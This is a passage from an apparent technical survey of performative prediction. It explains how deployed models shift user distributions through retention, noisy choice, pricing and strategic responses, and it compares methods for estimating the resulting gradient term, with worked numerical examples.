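*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava et al., 2018) studies the same problem for groups of users, such as people with different accents who use a speech recogniser. In each round, a fraction $\nu(R_k)$ of group $k$ stays, where $R_k$ is the group's average loss and $\nu$ decreases as the loss rises. A fixed number $b_k$ of new users also joins the group. The developer then retrains the model on the current users, so a group with high loss contributes less data, and its loss may rise further.

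The simplest example has two groups, with data at −1 and +1. The model predicts one number $\theta$ for everyone, the loss is the squared error, and the share of group $k$ that stays each round is $e^{-R_k}$, where $R_k$ is the group's loss. If the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and both have a loss of 1. This is fair but unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, the retrained prediction moves towards that group's mean, fewer of its members leave, and the difference in size grows by about 10% per round. The only other resting points are the two group means, where one group has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 4.

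If we hold $\theta$ fixed until the groups reach their long-run sizes, $b_k/(1-e^{-R_k})$, those sizes define a distribution map. At $\theta=0$ the loss term is zero because the groups are equally large. The distribution term of the average loss is also zero, because both groups have the same loss and changing their relative sizes doesn't change the average.

The fair point is therefore stationary, but it is a local maximum. At $\theta=0.1$ the groups have losses of 1.21 and 0.81. If the groups were still the same size, the average would be 1.01, slightly worse than at the fair point. But users with a high loss leave, so the better-served group settles at about 56% of the users and the average falls to about 0.987.

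Hashimoto and colleagues also simulate a classification task in which two groups start with the same size and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations gradually favour one group, and after 500 rounds almost no data come from the other.

To penalise departures, the developer would have to know who left and what loss made them leave. Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimise the worst average loss over all distributions close to the observed one. This gives more weight to users with a high loss and limits the loss of every group above a minimum size, even if the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group. The distribution still depends on the model, but a group whose loss stays limited is less likely to disappear.

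The later paper *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) considers how several fairness rules affect this loop, including one that requires the same decision parameter for both groups.

### Noisy choice

So far users have always chosen the better option. Su and Dean's random users didn't add a distribution term either, because their choices don't depend on the models at all. The result changes if users make mistakes more often when the services are similar. A common model for this is logit choice, which Su and Dean call Boltzmann-rational. User $x$ chooses service $i$ with probability

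$$q_i=\frac{e^{-\alpha\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha\ell_j}},$$

where $\ell_i$ is short for $\ell(x,\theta_i)$. If $\alpha=0$, the choice is completely random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the user becomes more and more likely to pick the best service. With $\alpha=10$ in the uniform example, a user at 0.3 has losses of 0 and 0.16 and picks service 1 about 83% of the time.

The expected loss of one user is $\bar\ell=\sum_j q_j\ell_j$. If we raise $\ell_i$ slightly, $q_i$ falls at rate $\alpha q_i(1-q_i)$, and every other $q_j$ rises at rate $\alpha q_iq_j$. With the losses held fixed, these changes in the probabilities alter the expected loss at the rate

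$$-\alpha q_i(1-q_i)\,\ell_i+\alpha q_i\sum_{j\ne i}q_j\ell_j=-\alpha q_i\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

The loss term contributes $q_i$. Adding the two and averaging over users gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\bar\ell]=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[q_i\,\big(1-\alpha(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i\Big].$$

Each user's gradient is multiplied by $1 - \alpha(\ell - \bar{\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the user's loss at this service and $\bar{\ell}$ is their average loss over their choices. This factor is greater than 1 if the service is better than average for the user, because improving the service also attracts the user to a good choice.

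The factor can also be negative. With $\alpha=10$, a user at 0.7 has a loss of 0.16 at service 1 and zero at service 2, and chooses service 1 about 17% of the time. The factor for service 1 is about −0.33. If service 1 lowers this user's loss from 0.16 to 0.15, the expected loss rises from about 0.0269 to about 0.0274, because the user chooses service 1 more often even though its loss is still higher than service 2's.

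This explains why, as Su and Dean note in Remark 4.4, the gradient for one service unavoidably depends on the losses of the others under this kind of choice. To compute $\bar\ell$, the service would have to know how well its competitors would have served each of its users. The weight $q_i$ poses no such difficulty, because users already arrive at service $i$ with that probability.

### How the term fades as choices get sharper

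With two services, a user contributes $\alpha q_1q_2(\ell_2-\ell_1)\nabla\ell_1$ to the distribution term for service 1. If the user's two losses differ, one of the probabilities shrinks exponentially as $\alpha$ grows, which outweighs the factor $\alpha$. Only users whose losses differ by roughly $1/\alpha$ or less still matter, and their number shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. Their contributions also have opposite signs on the two sides of the boundary $\ell_1=\ell_2$ and largely cancel.

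For services at 0.3 and 0.7, the integrals give these derivatives in $\theta_1$:

| $\alpha$ | Loss term | Distribution term | Full derivative of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1669 | 0.0325 | −0.1344 |
| 10 | 0.0043 | 0.0735 | 0.0777 |
| 100 | 0.0495 | 0.0010 | 0.0505 |
| limit | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

For large $\alpha$ the distribution term is about $10.3/\alpha^2$, so a tenfold increase in $\alpha$ makes it about a hundred times smaller. It does not shrink over the whole range of $\alpha$, because it is zero for completely random choice and makes up almost the entire gradient at $\alpha=10$.

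Whether a given $\alpha$ is large depends on the scale of the losses. If we changed units so that every loss was multiplied by a hundred, we would have to divide $\alpha$ by a hundred to describe the same behaviour. The important quantity is how often users pick a service that is noticeably worse for them.

### The log-sum of discrete-choice economics

The same noisy users produce no distribution term at all if we change the objective to

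$$S(x)=-\frac1\alpha\log\sum_j e^{-\alpha\ell_j}.$$

Differentiating in $\ell_i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial\ell_i}=\frac{e^{-\alpha\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha\ell_j}}=q_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \nabla_{\theta_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x[S]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[q_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i\big].$$

This equals the loss term for every value of $\alpha$, so the loss-term column of the table gives the full derivative of the log-sum objective.

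Economists derive this formula by assuming that users don't make mistakes. Each user picks the service that is best for them, taking into account personal likes and dislikes that the loss doesn't capture. If these preferences follow a Gumbel distribution, an outside observer sees logit choice. Up to a constant, $S$ is then the average of the lowest loss as users perceive it. Users' choices therefore minimize the objective again, and the envelope argument applies.

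The result also holds beyond logit choice. The Williams–Daly–Zachary theorem says that the gradient of the expected utility of the best option equals the choice probabilities. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026) states it for personal reasons with any continuous density that is positive everywhere. The theorem takes its name from work in the 1970s on travel demand, where the options are routes or means of transport. In *On the Formation of Travel Demand Models and Economic Evaluation Measures*, Williams (1977) wanted to derive both the model that predicts people's trips and the measure of how much they benefit from the same theory of rational choice. Rosen and Small (1981), in *Applied Welfare Economics with Discrete Choice Models*, addressed the general question of how to measure the effect of government programmes on consumers who choose between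 separate options.

Lin, Yin and Liu (2026), in *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models*, show that we don't need to assume random personal reasons either. They let a person choose the probabilities directly, trading off the average utility of the options against a convex penalty on the probabilities. Written with losses, logit choice solves

$$\min_{q}\ \sum_i q_i\ell_i+\frac1\alpha\sum_i q_i\log q_i.$$

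The second part is lowest when all options are equally likely, so it rewards spreading one's choices. The minimum of the sum of the two parts is $S$. If the objective includes both parts, its gradient is the average of the $\nabla\ell_i$ weighted by $q_i$. If it includes only the first part, it is the expected loss, and its gradient also has the distribution term. Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for any strictly convex penalty that meets mild technical conditions, including penalties under which people ignore some options completely.

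The choice between the two objectives depends on why users choose a service with a higher loss. In the earlier example, the loss at service 1 for the user at 0.7 falls from 0.16 to 0.15. If they pick service 1 by mistake, the improvement harms them on average because it makes the mistake more likely. If they pick it because they like something else about it, the improvement helps them, and $S$ falls from about −0.0184 to about −0.0201. We can't tell which explanation is right from data on choices alone, because both predict the same choice probabilities.

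Su and Dean describe their noisy users as people with limited information who sometimes make mistakes, which suggests the expected loss as the objective. They tested MSGD with logit choice on census data, using $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.5 and 1, and found that it still converged, although their proof doesn't cover this case. One explanation is that MSGD descends the log-sum objective, because only the chosen service updates its model and the average update for service $i$ is therefore proportional to $q_i\nabla\ell_i$. The point it converges to is generally not a stationary point of the expected loss.

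### Choosing by price or brand

Users may also know exactly what they want but care about more than the loss. Suppose service 1 costs 0.08 more than service 2, in the same units as the loss, and users pick the service with the lowest sum of loss and price. With services at 0.3 and 0.7, the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.4. A user at 0.4 has a loss of 0.01 at service 1 and 0.09 at service 2, so the price difference of 0.08 makes the two sums equal.

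The loss term for service 1 is now 0.08. If the objective adds up only the losses, the bracket at the boundary is $0.01-0.09=-0.08$. The boundary moves at speed 0.25, so the distribution term is −0.02 and the full derivative is 0.06. In general,

$$\text{distribution term}=\int_\Gamma (r_2-r_1)\,p(x)\,v_n(x)\,dS,$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the prices. If the objective also counts what users pay, the two options tie at the boundary, the distribution term is zero, and the derivative is 0.08.

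However, users' payments are income for the services. If we measure the welfare of users and services together, and serving a user costs nothing, the payments cancel and only the losses remain. The distribution term is then −0.02 again, because users still choose by price but the objective no longer depends on it.

Brand loyalty can have the same effect. If every user will accept an extra loss of up to 0.08 to stay with service 2, the boundary is again at 0.4 and the same calculation applies. Whether the distribution term vanishes depends on whether the objective includes the pleasure of using a favourite brand as a benefit.

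In the model by Narang and colleagues, each user has a fixed favourite service and chooses it with probability $\tau$, regardless of how good its model is. Otherwise they choose the service with the lowest loss. Suppose $\tau=0.5$, both services cost the same, and users below 0.6 have service 1 as their favourite. A user at 0.6 has a loss of 0.09 at service 1 and 0.01 at service 2, so the two options are far from tied. But the boundary at 0.6 never moves, because the preferences are fixed, so its speed $v_n$ is zero and it adds nothing to the distribution term.

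Loyal users do change the loss term. In this example, those who follow their favourite brand contribute zero to the derivative for service 1, since 0.3 is the middle of their range, and those who choose by loss contribute half of 0.05. The total derivative is therefore 0.025, with no distribution term. Alignment matters only for people who change their behaviour when the model changes, not for people who choose badly but always in the same way.

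### Changing one's features at a cost

People who stay with one service may change their own features instead. The boundary formula doesn't apply then, but the moving-point form does, and the same test works. Suppose a person who starts with features $u$ chooses new features $z$ to minimise $\ell(z;\theta)+k(u,z)$, where $k$ is the private cost of the change. At the best choice the slope of this sum in $z$ is zero, so $\nabla_z\ell=-\nabla_zk$. If the objective counts only the loss, its distribution term is

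$$\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_z\ell(z;\theta)\right]=-\,\mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\Big(\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_zk(u,z)\right].$$

If the objective includes $k$ as well, the two slopes cancel for every person, and the distribution term is zero.

Suppose a bus leaves $\theta$ minutes after the hour, and a passenger would like to leave at minute $u$. If the passenger arrives at minute $z$, they incur a loss of $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ for missing the bus or waiting for it, plus a penalty of $\tfrac12(z-u)^2$ for changing their plans. They minimize the total by arriving halfway between $u$ and $\theta$. With $u=20$ and $\theta=30$, the passenger arrives at minute 25.

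The loss term is $\theta-z=5$. When the bus leaves one minute later, the passenger arrives half a minute later, and the slope of the loss in $z$ is $-5$, so the distribution term is $-2.5$. The total derivative of the loss, not counting the passenger's effort, is therefore $5-2.5=2.5$. But passengers reduce their loss by rearranging their day, and a planner who ignores that effort underestimates the benefit of an earlier bus. The loss plus the effort is $(\theta-u)^2/4$, whose derivative is 5, the same as the loss term.

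Including people's costs in the objective helps only if their preferences otherwise agree with it. Suppose a bank gives each applicant a score $\theta z$, and one applicant won't repay the loan. The applicant wants a high score but incurs a cost of $\tfrac12(z-u)^2$ for changing the feature from $u$ to $z$, so the best choice is $z=u+\theta$. Cyffers and colleagues assume a shift of this kind for people in the unfavoured class, without deriving it from a cost. The bank wants this applicant's score to be low, and we can measure its loss with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{\theta z})$.

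When $\theta=1$ and $u=-1$, the applicant moves to $z=0$, the loss term is zero, and the distribution term is 0.5. Adding the applicant's cost of $\theta^2/2$ to the objective raises the distribution term to 1.5. When the bank relies more heavily on this feature, both its loss and the applicant's effort increase, and the objective leaves out the applicant's gain from a higher score.

### Purely adversarial responses

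The distribution term can vanish again if people want the exact opposite of the objective. Suppose an opponent picks $z$ from a fixed set to maximize the loss. The envelope argument applies to maxima as well as minima, so wherever the gradient exists, it is the average of $\nabla_\theta\ell$ at the points the opponent chooses. Developers rely on this when they train a model against worst-case changes to its inputs. They find the worst input for the current model, then differentiate the loss as if that input were fixed.

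We can see why this works in a case with two features. Suppose the applicant can move a distance of at most 1, and the bank's loss rises with the score $\theta^\top z$. The worst response for the bank is a move of the full distance in the direction of $\theta$. If $\theta$ turns slightly, the applicant's position moves along a circle, at right angles to $\theta$, so the score under the current $\theta$ does not change to first order.

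Even when people respond by maximizing the loss, the distribution term can remain if the set of possible responses depends on the model. Cyffers and colleagues show that the performative risk in their classification problem equals an adversarial risk, in which members of the unfavoured class move to maximize the loss. The distance they can move grows with the parameters. When the shift equals $\theta$ itself, the limit on that distance is the length of $\theta$, so a longer $\theta$ moves people further in the direction that raises the loss. In the example with one feature, this growth accounts for the whole distribution term of 0.5. If the limit had stayed at 1, the term would have been zero.

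The growing limit also discourages large parameters. In the one-feature example, moving from $u$ to $u+\theta$ raises the applicant's score by $\theta^2$, so the effect is much like adding a penalty on large parameters to the bank's objective. Cyffers and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of the optimal parameters, and this bound falls as people react more strongly.

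## Estimating the distribution term when it is not zero

If the distribution term is not zero, a developer who wants the full gradient has to estimate both how the expected loss would change if the data distribution shifted slightly in a given way and how the distribution shifts when the parameters change.

In the small shop, where average demand is $10-\theta$ units at a price of $\theta$ dollars, the distribution term at 6 dollars is $(-6)\times(-1)$. The first factor is the change in loss per extra unit sold, and the second is the change in sales per extra dollar of price. The shop can work out only the first factor at its current price.

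Kehrenberg and colleagues rank methods by how much of the distribution map the developer can model. Some methods require a formula for the density of the data. Others only require a rule for how individual data points move, and the least demanding ones only require samples from deployed models. We take them in that order. (A developer with a good simulator of people's reactions is in an easier position, because simulated deployments cost almost nothing.)

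### Inferring the shift from past deployments

Izzo and colleagues call their method performative gradient descent, or PerfGD. It assumes that the developer knows the family of the data distribution, for example normal with a fixed variance, but not how the mean $f(\theta)$ depends on the model. Each step has four parts:

1. Deploy the current model, collect a sample, and average $\nabla_\theta\ell$ over it to get the loss term.
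2. Estimate the distribution's own parameters from the same sample. For normal data this is the sample mean.
3. Compare the current deployment with the last $H$ deployments. If the columns of $\Delta\theta$ hold the differences in the model's parameters and those of $\Delta f$ the differences in the estimated means, then $df/d\theta\approx\Delta f\,(\Delta\theta)^{\dagger}$. The symbol $\dagger$ stands for the pseudo-inverse, which here gives the least-squares fit of a linear relation.
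4. Insert this slope into the score, average the loss times the score over the sample, and take a gradient step using the sum of both terms.

The first $H$ updates use the loss term alone, because there is no history yet.

Suppose the shop starts at 4 dollars with a step size of 0.1, and ignore noise for now. The loss term is −6, so the first update raises the price to 4.60 dollars. Average sales fall from 6 to 5.4, which gives a slope of $-0.6/0.6=-1$. At the new price, the loss term is −5.4 and the distribution term is +4.6, so the next update raises the price by only 0.08 dollars. Later updates move the price towards the optimum of 5 dollars.

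After the initial phase, PerfGD needs one deployment per step. But $H$ must be at least the number of parameters, so a model with a thousand parameters needs at least a thousand deployments before its first corrected step.

Noise causes more trouble as the method gets closer to the optimum, because the steps become shorter. Average demand falls by only 0.08 units between 4.60 and 4.68 dollars. If weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution, the shop would have to average about 3,400 weeks at each price to reduce the standard error of each average to half that difference.

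The convergence guarantee of Izzo and colleagues reflects this. Their main theorem covers a model with one parameter, one-dimensional normal data with fixed variance, and a history of one step. It assumes that:

- the mean $f$ has bounded first and second derivatives;
- the estimate of the mean is never off by more than $\delta$;
- the loss is bounded;
- the true and the estimated gradient are bounded;
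- the true gradient changes at a bounded rate;
- the performative risk is convex;
- the estimated gradient stays above a threshold $g$, below which the method stops.

With $g$ proportional to $\delta^{1/5}$, the smallest squared gradient over $T$ steps is at most of order $\sqrt{1/T+\delta^{4/5}}$. The bound on the gradient itself doesn't fall below order $\delta^{1/5}$, however many steps one takes. Halving this limit requires an estimation error 32 times smaller. Since the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, that takes about a thousand times as much data per deployment.

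The theorem does not cover even the shop with normally distributed demand, because its loss $-\theta z$ is unbounded. But in simulations, the method also works well when the conditions of the proof do not hold. Izzo and colleagues report that it finds the optimal prices for five goods at once, and that it still works when the mean is a square-root function instead of a linear one. For a simulated spam filter, it reaches a performative risk about 9% lower than descent on the loss term alone.

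A more basic weakness is that PerfGD can estimate the distribution's response only in directions in which it has already moved. If all past steps lie on one line, the pseudo-inverse sets the estimated response in every other direction to zero. In the two-parameter problem of Hamaguchi and colleagues, the loss term is zero at the start, so the first $H$ updates do not change the parameters. PerfGD then has no differences from which to estimate the response, and it never moves.

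### Measuring the shift with small test deployments

To avoid this, Hamaguchi and colleagues change the model on purpose. Their method also assumes a known family of distributions, with unknown parameters $\beta(\theta)$. For a model with $n$ parameters, one step goes as follows:

1. Deploy the current model, collect $b$ data points, and estimate $\beta$.
2. For each of the $n$ parameters, deploy the model with that parameter raised by $\delta$, then with it lowered by $\delta$. Collect $b$ data points each time and estimate $\beta$ again.
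3. Divide the difference between each pair of estimates by $2\delta$. This gives the slope of $\beta$ with respect to that parameter.
4. Compute the loss term and the expected product of loss and score from the fitted density, using a formula or numerical integration. This requires no further data.
5. Multiply the product by the slopes to get the distribution term, add the loss term, and take a gradient step.

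At 6 dollars with $\delta=1$, the shop would also try 7 and 5 dollars. It would sell an average of 3 units at 7 dollars and 5 units at 5 dollars, so the slope of mean demand is $(3-5)/2=-1$. For Poisson sales, the expected product of the loss and the score is −6, with the score now taken with respect to mean demand instead of price. Multiplying this by the slope gives a distribution term of +6, as before.

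The choice of $\delta$ is a compromise. A small $\delta$ amplifies the noise, since we divide by it, while a large one measures the average slope over a wide range instead of the slope at the current model. Hamaguchi and colleagues set $\delta=b^{-1/6}$, which is about 0.32 for a thousand data points per deployment and 0.1 for a million. The expected squared error of the gradient is then at most

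$$\frac{C_1}{b}+\frac{n\,C_2}{b^{2/3}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the problem but not on $n$ or $b$ directly. A thousand times as much data reduces the second part by a factor of one hundred.

The guarantee requires $\beta$ to have three continuous derivatives and the squared error in estimating $\beta$ to shrink like $1/b$, but it does not require normal data or a convex objective. The method then brings the average squared gradient below $\epsilon^2$ with on the order of $n^{2.5}/\epsilon^5$ data points. Hamaguchi and colleagues report that PerfGD needs on the order of $n^{1.5}/\epsilon^4$ where it works, and note that it may fail otherwise. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes 32 times as much data with the new method and 16 times as much with PerfGD.

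These figures are for data points, but deployments are often scarcer. The method takes $2n+1$ deployments per step and about $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. The same paper describes a variant that changes all parameters at once in random directions. This reduces the number of data points to order $n^2/\epsilon^5$, but it requires deploying $2nb$ altered models per step and collecting only a few data points from each. The variant would suit a platform that has little data but can deploy models easily, which is the opposite of the usual situation.

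A more practical variant reuses old measurements. It estimates all the slopes once, then remeasures the slope for one parameter every $K$ steps. With ten parameters and $K=10$, ten steps take 12 deployments after the initial round, compared with 210 for the full method. This saves a lot if the slopes change slowly, but it has no convergence proof.

Both variants work poorly when people react only weakly, because the measured differences are then mostly noise. The distribution term is also small in that case, as long as the loss isn't very sensitive to the data.

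### Using the movement without the density

Cyffers and colleagues drop the requirement of a known density. They use the moving-point form, which averages the speed of each data point times the slope of the loss. If all data points shift by $\Pi\theta$, where $\Pi$ is a matrix, the estimate from $N$ data points is

$$\Pi^\top\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta).$$

A developer who knows $\Pi$ needs only one deployment per step, and the estimate is unbiased for any data distribution. An error in $\Pi$ carries over to the estimated distribution term, so if the assumed $\Pi$ is half the true one, the estimated term is half its true size.

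Even if we know the density, the moving-point estimator can be much less noisy than the score estimator. Cyffers and colleagues compare the two for the loss $\tfrac12\|z-\theta\|^2$ and data $z=\Pi\theta+u$, where $u$ is normal noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. Let $a=\Pi\theta-\theta$ be the offset between the mean of the data and the prediction. The covariance of the moving-point estimator is

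$$\frac1N\,\Pi^\top\big(\sigma^2 I\big)\,\Pi,$$

and that of the score estimator is

$$\frac1N\,\Pi^\top\Big(aa^\top+\Big[\tfrac{(d+2)(d+4)}{4}\,\sigma^2+\tfrac{d+4}{2}\,\|a\|^2+\tfrac{\|a\|^4}{4\sigma^2}\Big]I\Big)\Pi.$$

If we subtract the best possible constant from the loss (a baseline), the covariance falls to

$$\frac1N\,\Pi^\top\Big(\big((1+\tfrac d2)\,\sigma^2+\|a\|^2\big)I+aa^\top\Big)\Pi.$$

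For unit noise and zero offset, all three expressions are a multiple of $\Pi^\top\Pi/N$:

| Dimensions | Moving-point | Score | Score with the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 42 | 6 |
| 100 | 1 | 2,652 | 51 |

In 10 dimensions, the score estimator thus needs 42 times as much data for the same precision. Subtracting the best baseline, which is 6 here, lowers that factor to 6. Hamaguchi and colleagues subtract the expected loss instead. Here the expected loss is 5 and subtracting it gives a factor of 7, so tuning the baseline further would gain little.

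Less noise in the data can make the score estimator worse. The term $\|a\|^4/(4\sigma^2)$ grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks, unless the prediction is exactly on target. With $d=10$, $\sigma=0.1$ and an offset of length 1, the factor in directions perpendicular to the offset is about 32 for the score estimator, compared with 0.01 for the moving-point estimator. A baseline reduces the 32 to about 1.06. When Cyffers and colleagues train a classifier on seven-dimensional data, the score estimator also becomes so erratic at low noise levels that the classifier can't learn.

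For counts and for losses that jump, the score estimator is still the one to use.

If the developer doesn't know $\Pi$, Cyffers and colleagues suggest estimating it by regressing the observed data, after each deployment, on the parameters of all models deployed so far. A penalty keeps the estimate small while data are scarce, so the first updates are close to descent on the loss term alone. A useful estimate takes about as many deployments as there are dimensions. In their simulations, this method works almost as well as knowing $\Pi$, though they have no proof that it converges. Since the estimate starts at zero, the method would also stall wherever PerfGD stalls because the loss term is initially zero.

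### Fitting the whole distribution map first

All these methods estimate the shift near the current model. One can also estimate the entire distribution map at the start and then optimise using that estimate, without further deployments.

Miller and colleagues work this out for location families, in which the data are $z=z_0+\mu\theta$ with an unknown matrix $\mu$ and a base point $z_0$ from a fixed distribution. In the first stage, they deploy randomly chosen models and find $\mu$ by ordinary least squares. They also deploy the model $\theta=0$ repeatedly to collect base points. In the second stage, they minimise

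$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(z_j+\hat\mu\theta;\,\theta)$$

over $\theta$, where $\hat\mu$ is the estimate and the $z_j$ are the base points. The parameters appear in both places, so an ordinary gradient of this sum contains an estimate of the distribution term.

If the data have about as many dimensions as the model has parameters, finding a solution within $\Delta$ of the lowest possible risk takes on the order of $n/\Delta$ data points, assuming a smooth, strongly convex loss and a correct model of the shift. In the first stage, the developer has to deploy at least $n$ different models to identify $\mu$, and those models affect real people during data collection. A bank, for example, would have to make actual lending decisions using models with random parameters.

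Lin and Zrnic (2024) generalise the idea to any parametric collection of distribution maps. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that Lin and Zrnic distinguish a statistical error, which comes from fitting to a finite sample, from a misspecification error, which remains because the collection doesn't contain the true map. If the two errors total at most $E$ for every model, the chosen model can be at most $2E$ worse than the best one, because the fitted risk may be too low by $E$ at the chosen model and too high by $E$ at the best one.

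More data reduce only the statistical error. Suppose the shop's demand isn't a straight line but stays near 10 units at low prices and collapses at around 5 dollars:

$$\text{average demand}=\frac{10}{1+(\theta/5)^4}.$$

The best price is about 3.80 dollars, with revenue of 28.5 dollars. If the shop tries prices of 1 and 3 dollars, it sells 9.98 and 8.85 units on average. A straight line through these points gives a best price of 9.33 dollars and predicts revenue of 49 dollars. At that price the shop would take in only about 7 dollars, and more data at 1 and 3 dollars would not correct the mistake. A method that measures the slope locally does better. The true gradient is −4.8 at 3 dollars and +1.2 at 4 dollars, so descent with small steps settles between them.

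Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe a more cautious approach by Xue and Sun. It considers all distribution maps within a certain distance of the fitted one and picks the model with the lowest worst-case risk. Their analysis and experiments show that this can keep the true risk low even if the fitted map is far off, but the developer has to choose the distance.

### Measuring only the risk

Derivative-free methods do without a model of the data. They treat the performative risk as a quantity that one can measure for any model by deploying it. The version that Miller and colleagues use as a comparison draws a random direction $u$ of length 1, deploys the model $\theta+\delta u$, and uses

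$$\nabla\mathrm{PR}(\theta)\approx\frac n\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{PR}(\theta+\delta u)\,u\big].$$

A one-point estimate of the gradient deploys a randomly perturbed model and measures its risk. It doesn't separate the two terms of the gradient, since deploying a model changes both the loss and the data. Each estimate takes one deployment but is extremely noisy. In the shop with demand $10-\theta$, at 6 dollars and with $\delta=1$, the shop tries either 7 dollars, with a risk of −21, or 5 dollars, with a risk of −25. Multiplying the risk by the sign of the price change and dividing by $\delta$ gives an estimate of −21 or +25. Their average is the correct gradient of +2, but both are far from it. Trying both prices and dividing the difference in risk by $2\delta$ gives $(-21+25)/2=2$ directly, but takes two deployments.

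These methods also work for markets in which users switch services, where the density form and the moving-point form both miss the distribution term. In the uniform example with services at 0.3 and 0.7, service 1 can measure its loss at 0.35 and 0.25, which gives about 0.01608 and 0.00901 and an estimated derivative of 0.0707. The true value is 0.07, of which 0.02 comes from the moving boundary. The service doesn't need to know where the boundary is or what its competitor does, as long as the competitor doesn't change its model between the two measurements.

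Derivative-free methods converge slowly. For a convex risk, Miller and colleagues estimate that these methods need about $n^2/\Delta^2$ data points, compared with $n/\Delta$ for their two-stage method. With ten parameters and $\Delta=0.01$, that is a million data points compared with a thousand, ignoring constants.

Without convexity, one can still look for a point where the gradient is close to zero. According to Hamaguchi and colleagues, the method by Hikima and Takeda (2025) needs on the order of $n^{2.5}/\epsilon^5$ data points to find one, or $n^2/\epsilon^5$ with random directions. Hamaguchi and colleagues' own method needs the same orders, so knowing the family of distributions and the formula for the loss doesn't improve the guarantee, and any advantage has to come from smaller constants. Liu, Li and Wai (2024), whom Kehrenberg and colleagues cite, use derivative-free steps in a setting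 where each new data point depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed model, so the data take time to adjust.

### Comparisons in simulation

Hamaguchi and colleagues test these approaches on four artificial problems, with ten trials each, and compare the final risks at the same number of data points. In the pricing problem, a seller prices ten goods. Demand for each good is a baseline of 12 to 13 units, minus 2 units per dollar of price. Prices start at the maximum of 5 dollars, where a good with baseline demand of 12.5 units earns 12.5 dollars. The best price for that good is 3.125 dollars, which earns about 19.5 dollars. Descent on the loss term alone stays at the maximum price, while both variants of the new method quickly approach the optimum.

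The paper uses a significance test to compare the variant that reuses slopes to every other method. With ten paired trials, the smallest p-value this test can give is 0.002, which means that one method did better in all ten. The variant beats PerfGD in all ten trials on the problem with no initial loss term, but loses all ten to the plug-in method on the problem with normal data and a linear shift. The plug-in method fits a linear shift to every problem, and in this one the true shift is linear.

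On the problem with no initial loss term, the plug-in method improves at first and then gets stuck. With parameters $x$ and $y$ between −1 and 1, the risk is

$$x+0.5y+x^2+0.5y^2,$$

and the part $x^2$ comes from a curved shift in the data. A linear fit to models spread evenly around zero leaves out the curve and therefore picks $x=-1$ with $y=-0.5$. The risk there is −0.125, better than 0 at the start but well above the minimum of −0.375 at $x=y=-0.5$.

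The derivative-free method reaches a lower median risk than the new variant on the problem with no initial loss term (p = 0.027), but the difference on the pricing problem isn't significant (p = 0.375). These problems have between two and ten parameters, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

Miller and colleagues find a much wider gap on a loan simulator in which applicants adjust their features to the bank's model. Their two-stage method converges after a few thousand data points, whereas the derivative-free method still hasn't fully converged after a million. When applicants react very strongly, the two-stage method loses only a little accuracy, but Miller and colleagues can't get the derivative-free method to work at all. The simulated applicants shift their features by a fixed multiple of $\theta$, exactly as the two-stage method assumes, so the experiment doesn't test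 the method under misspecification.

### Data that also change for other reasons

All these comparisons assume that only the model changes the data. Suppose the shop raises its price from 6.00 to 6.10 dollars just as the season ends, and average demand falls by 0.1 units because of the price and by another 0.2 because of the season. A method that compares the two deployments gets a slope of −3 instead of −1 and overestimates the distribution term by a factor of three.

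*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models this as a mixture of two data sources. In round $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the data comes from an external source that changes over time but doesn't react to the model. The rest comes from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The external part has no distribution term, so the distribution term in round $t$ is $1-\alpha_t$ times that of $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ alone.

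They show that a derivative-free method can follow the moving optimum if the performative risk is convex in every round. Over $T$ rounds, its total excess risk is at most of order

$$n\sqrt T\,\Big(1+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta^{\mathrm{PO}}_t-\theta^{\mathrm{PO}}_{t+1}\|\Big),$$

where $\theta^{\mathrm{PO}}_t$ is the optimal point in round $t$. If the optimum stays in place, the average excess per round falls like $n/\sqrt T$. If it moves by a constant amount in each round, the sum grows in proportion to $T$ and the bound no longer promises any improvement.

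### When a correct gradient leads to the optimum

Even with an exact gradient, gradient descent can end at a stationary point that isn't optimal. This can't happen if the performative risk is convex, but a convex loss doesn't guarantee that the performative risk is convex.

Miller and colleagues give a general condition. Suppose the loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that its second derivative is at least $\gamma$ in every direction. Suppose also that $\nabla_\theta\ell$ changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of change in the data, and that the data shift by at most $\varepsilon$ per unit of change in the model. The last distance is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other. Then the performative risk is convex if

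$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\gamma}{2\beta},$$

provided that a condition called mixture dominance also holds. It requires that, for any fixed loss function from the problem, the data produced by a weighted average of two models have no higher expected loss than the same weighted mix of the data produced by each. In other words, the decoupled risk is convex in the parameters that shape the data.

The threshold is sharp for the biased coin, where $\gamma=\beta=2$ and the second derivative of the performative risk is exactly $2-4\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ the risk is convex, so following a correct gradient leads to the optimal value of 0.333. Above $\varepsilon=0.5$ the only stationary point is a maximum.

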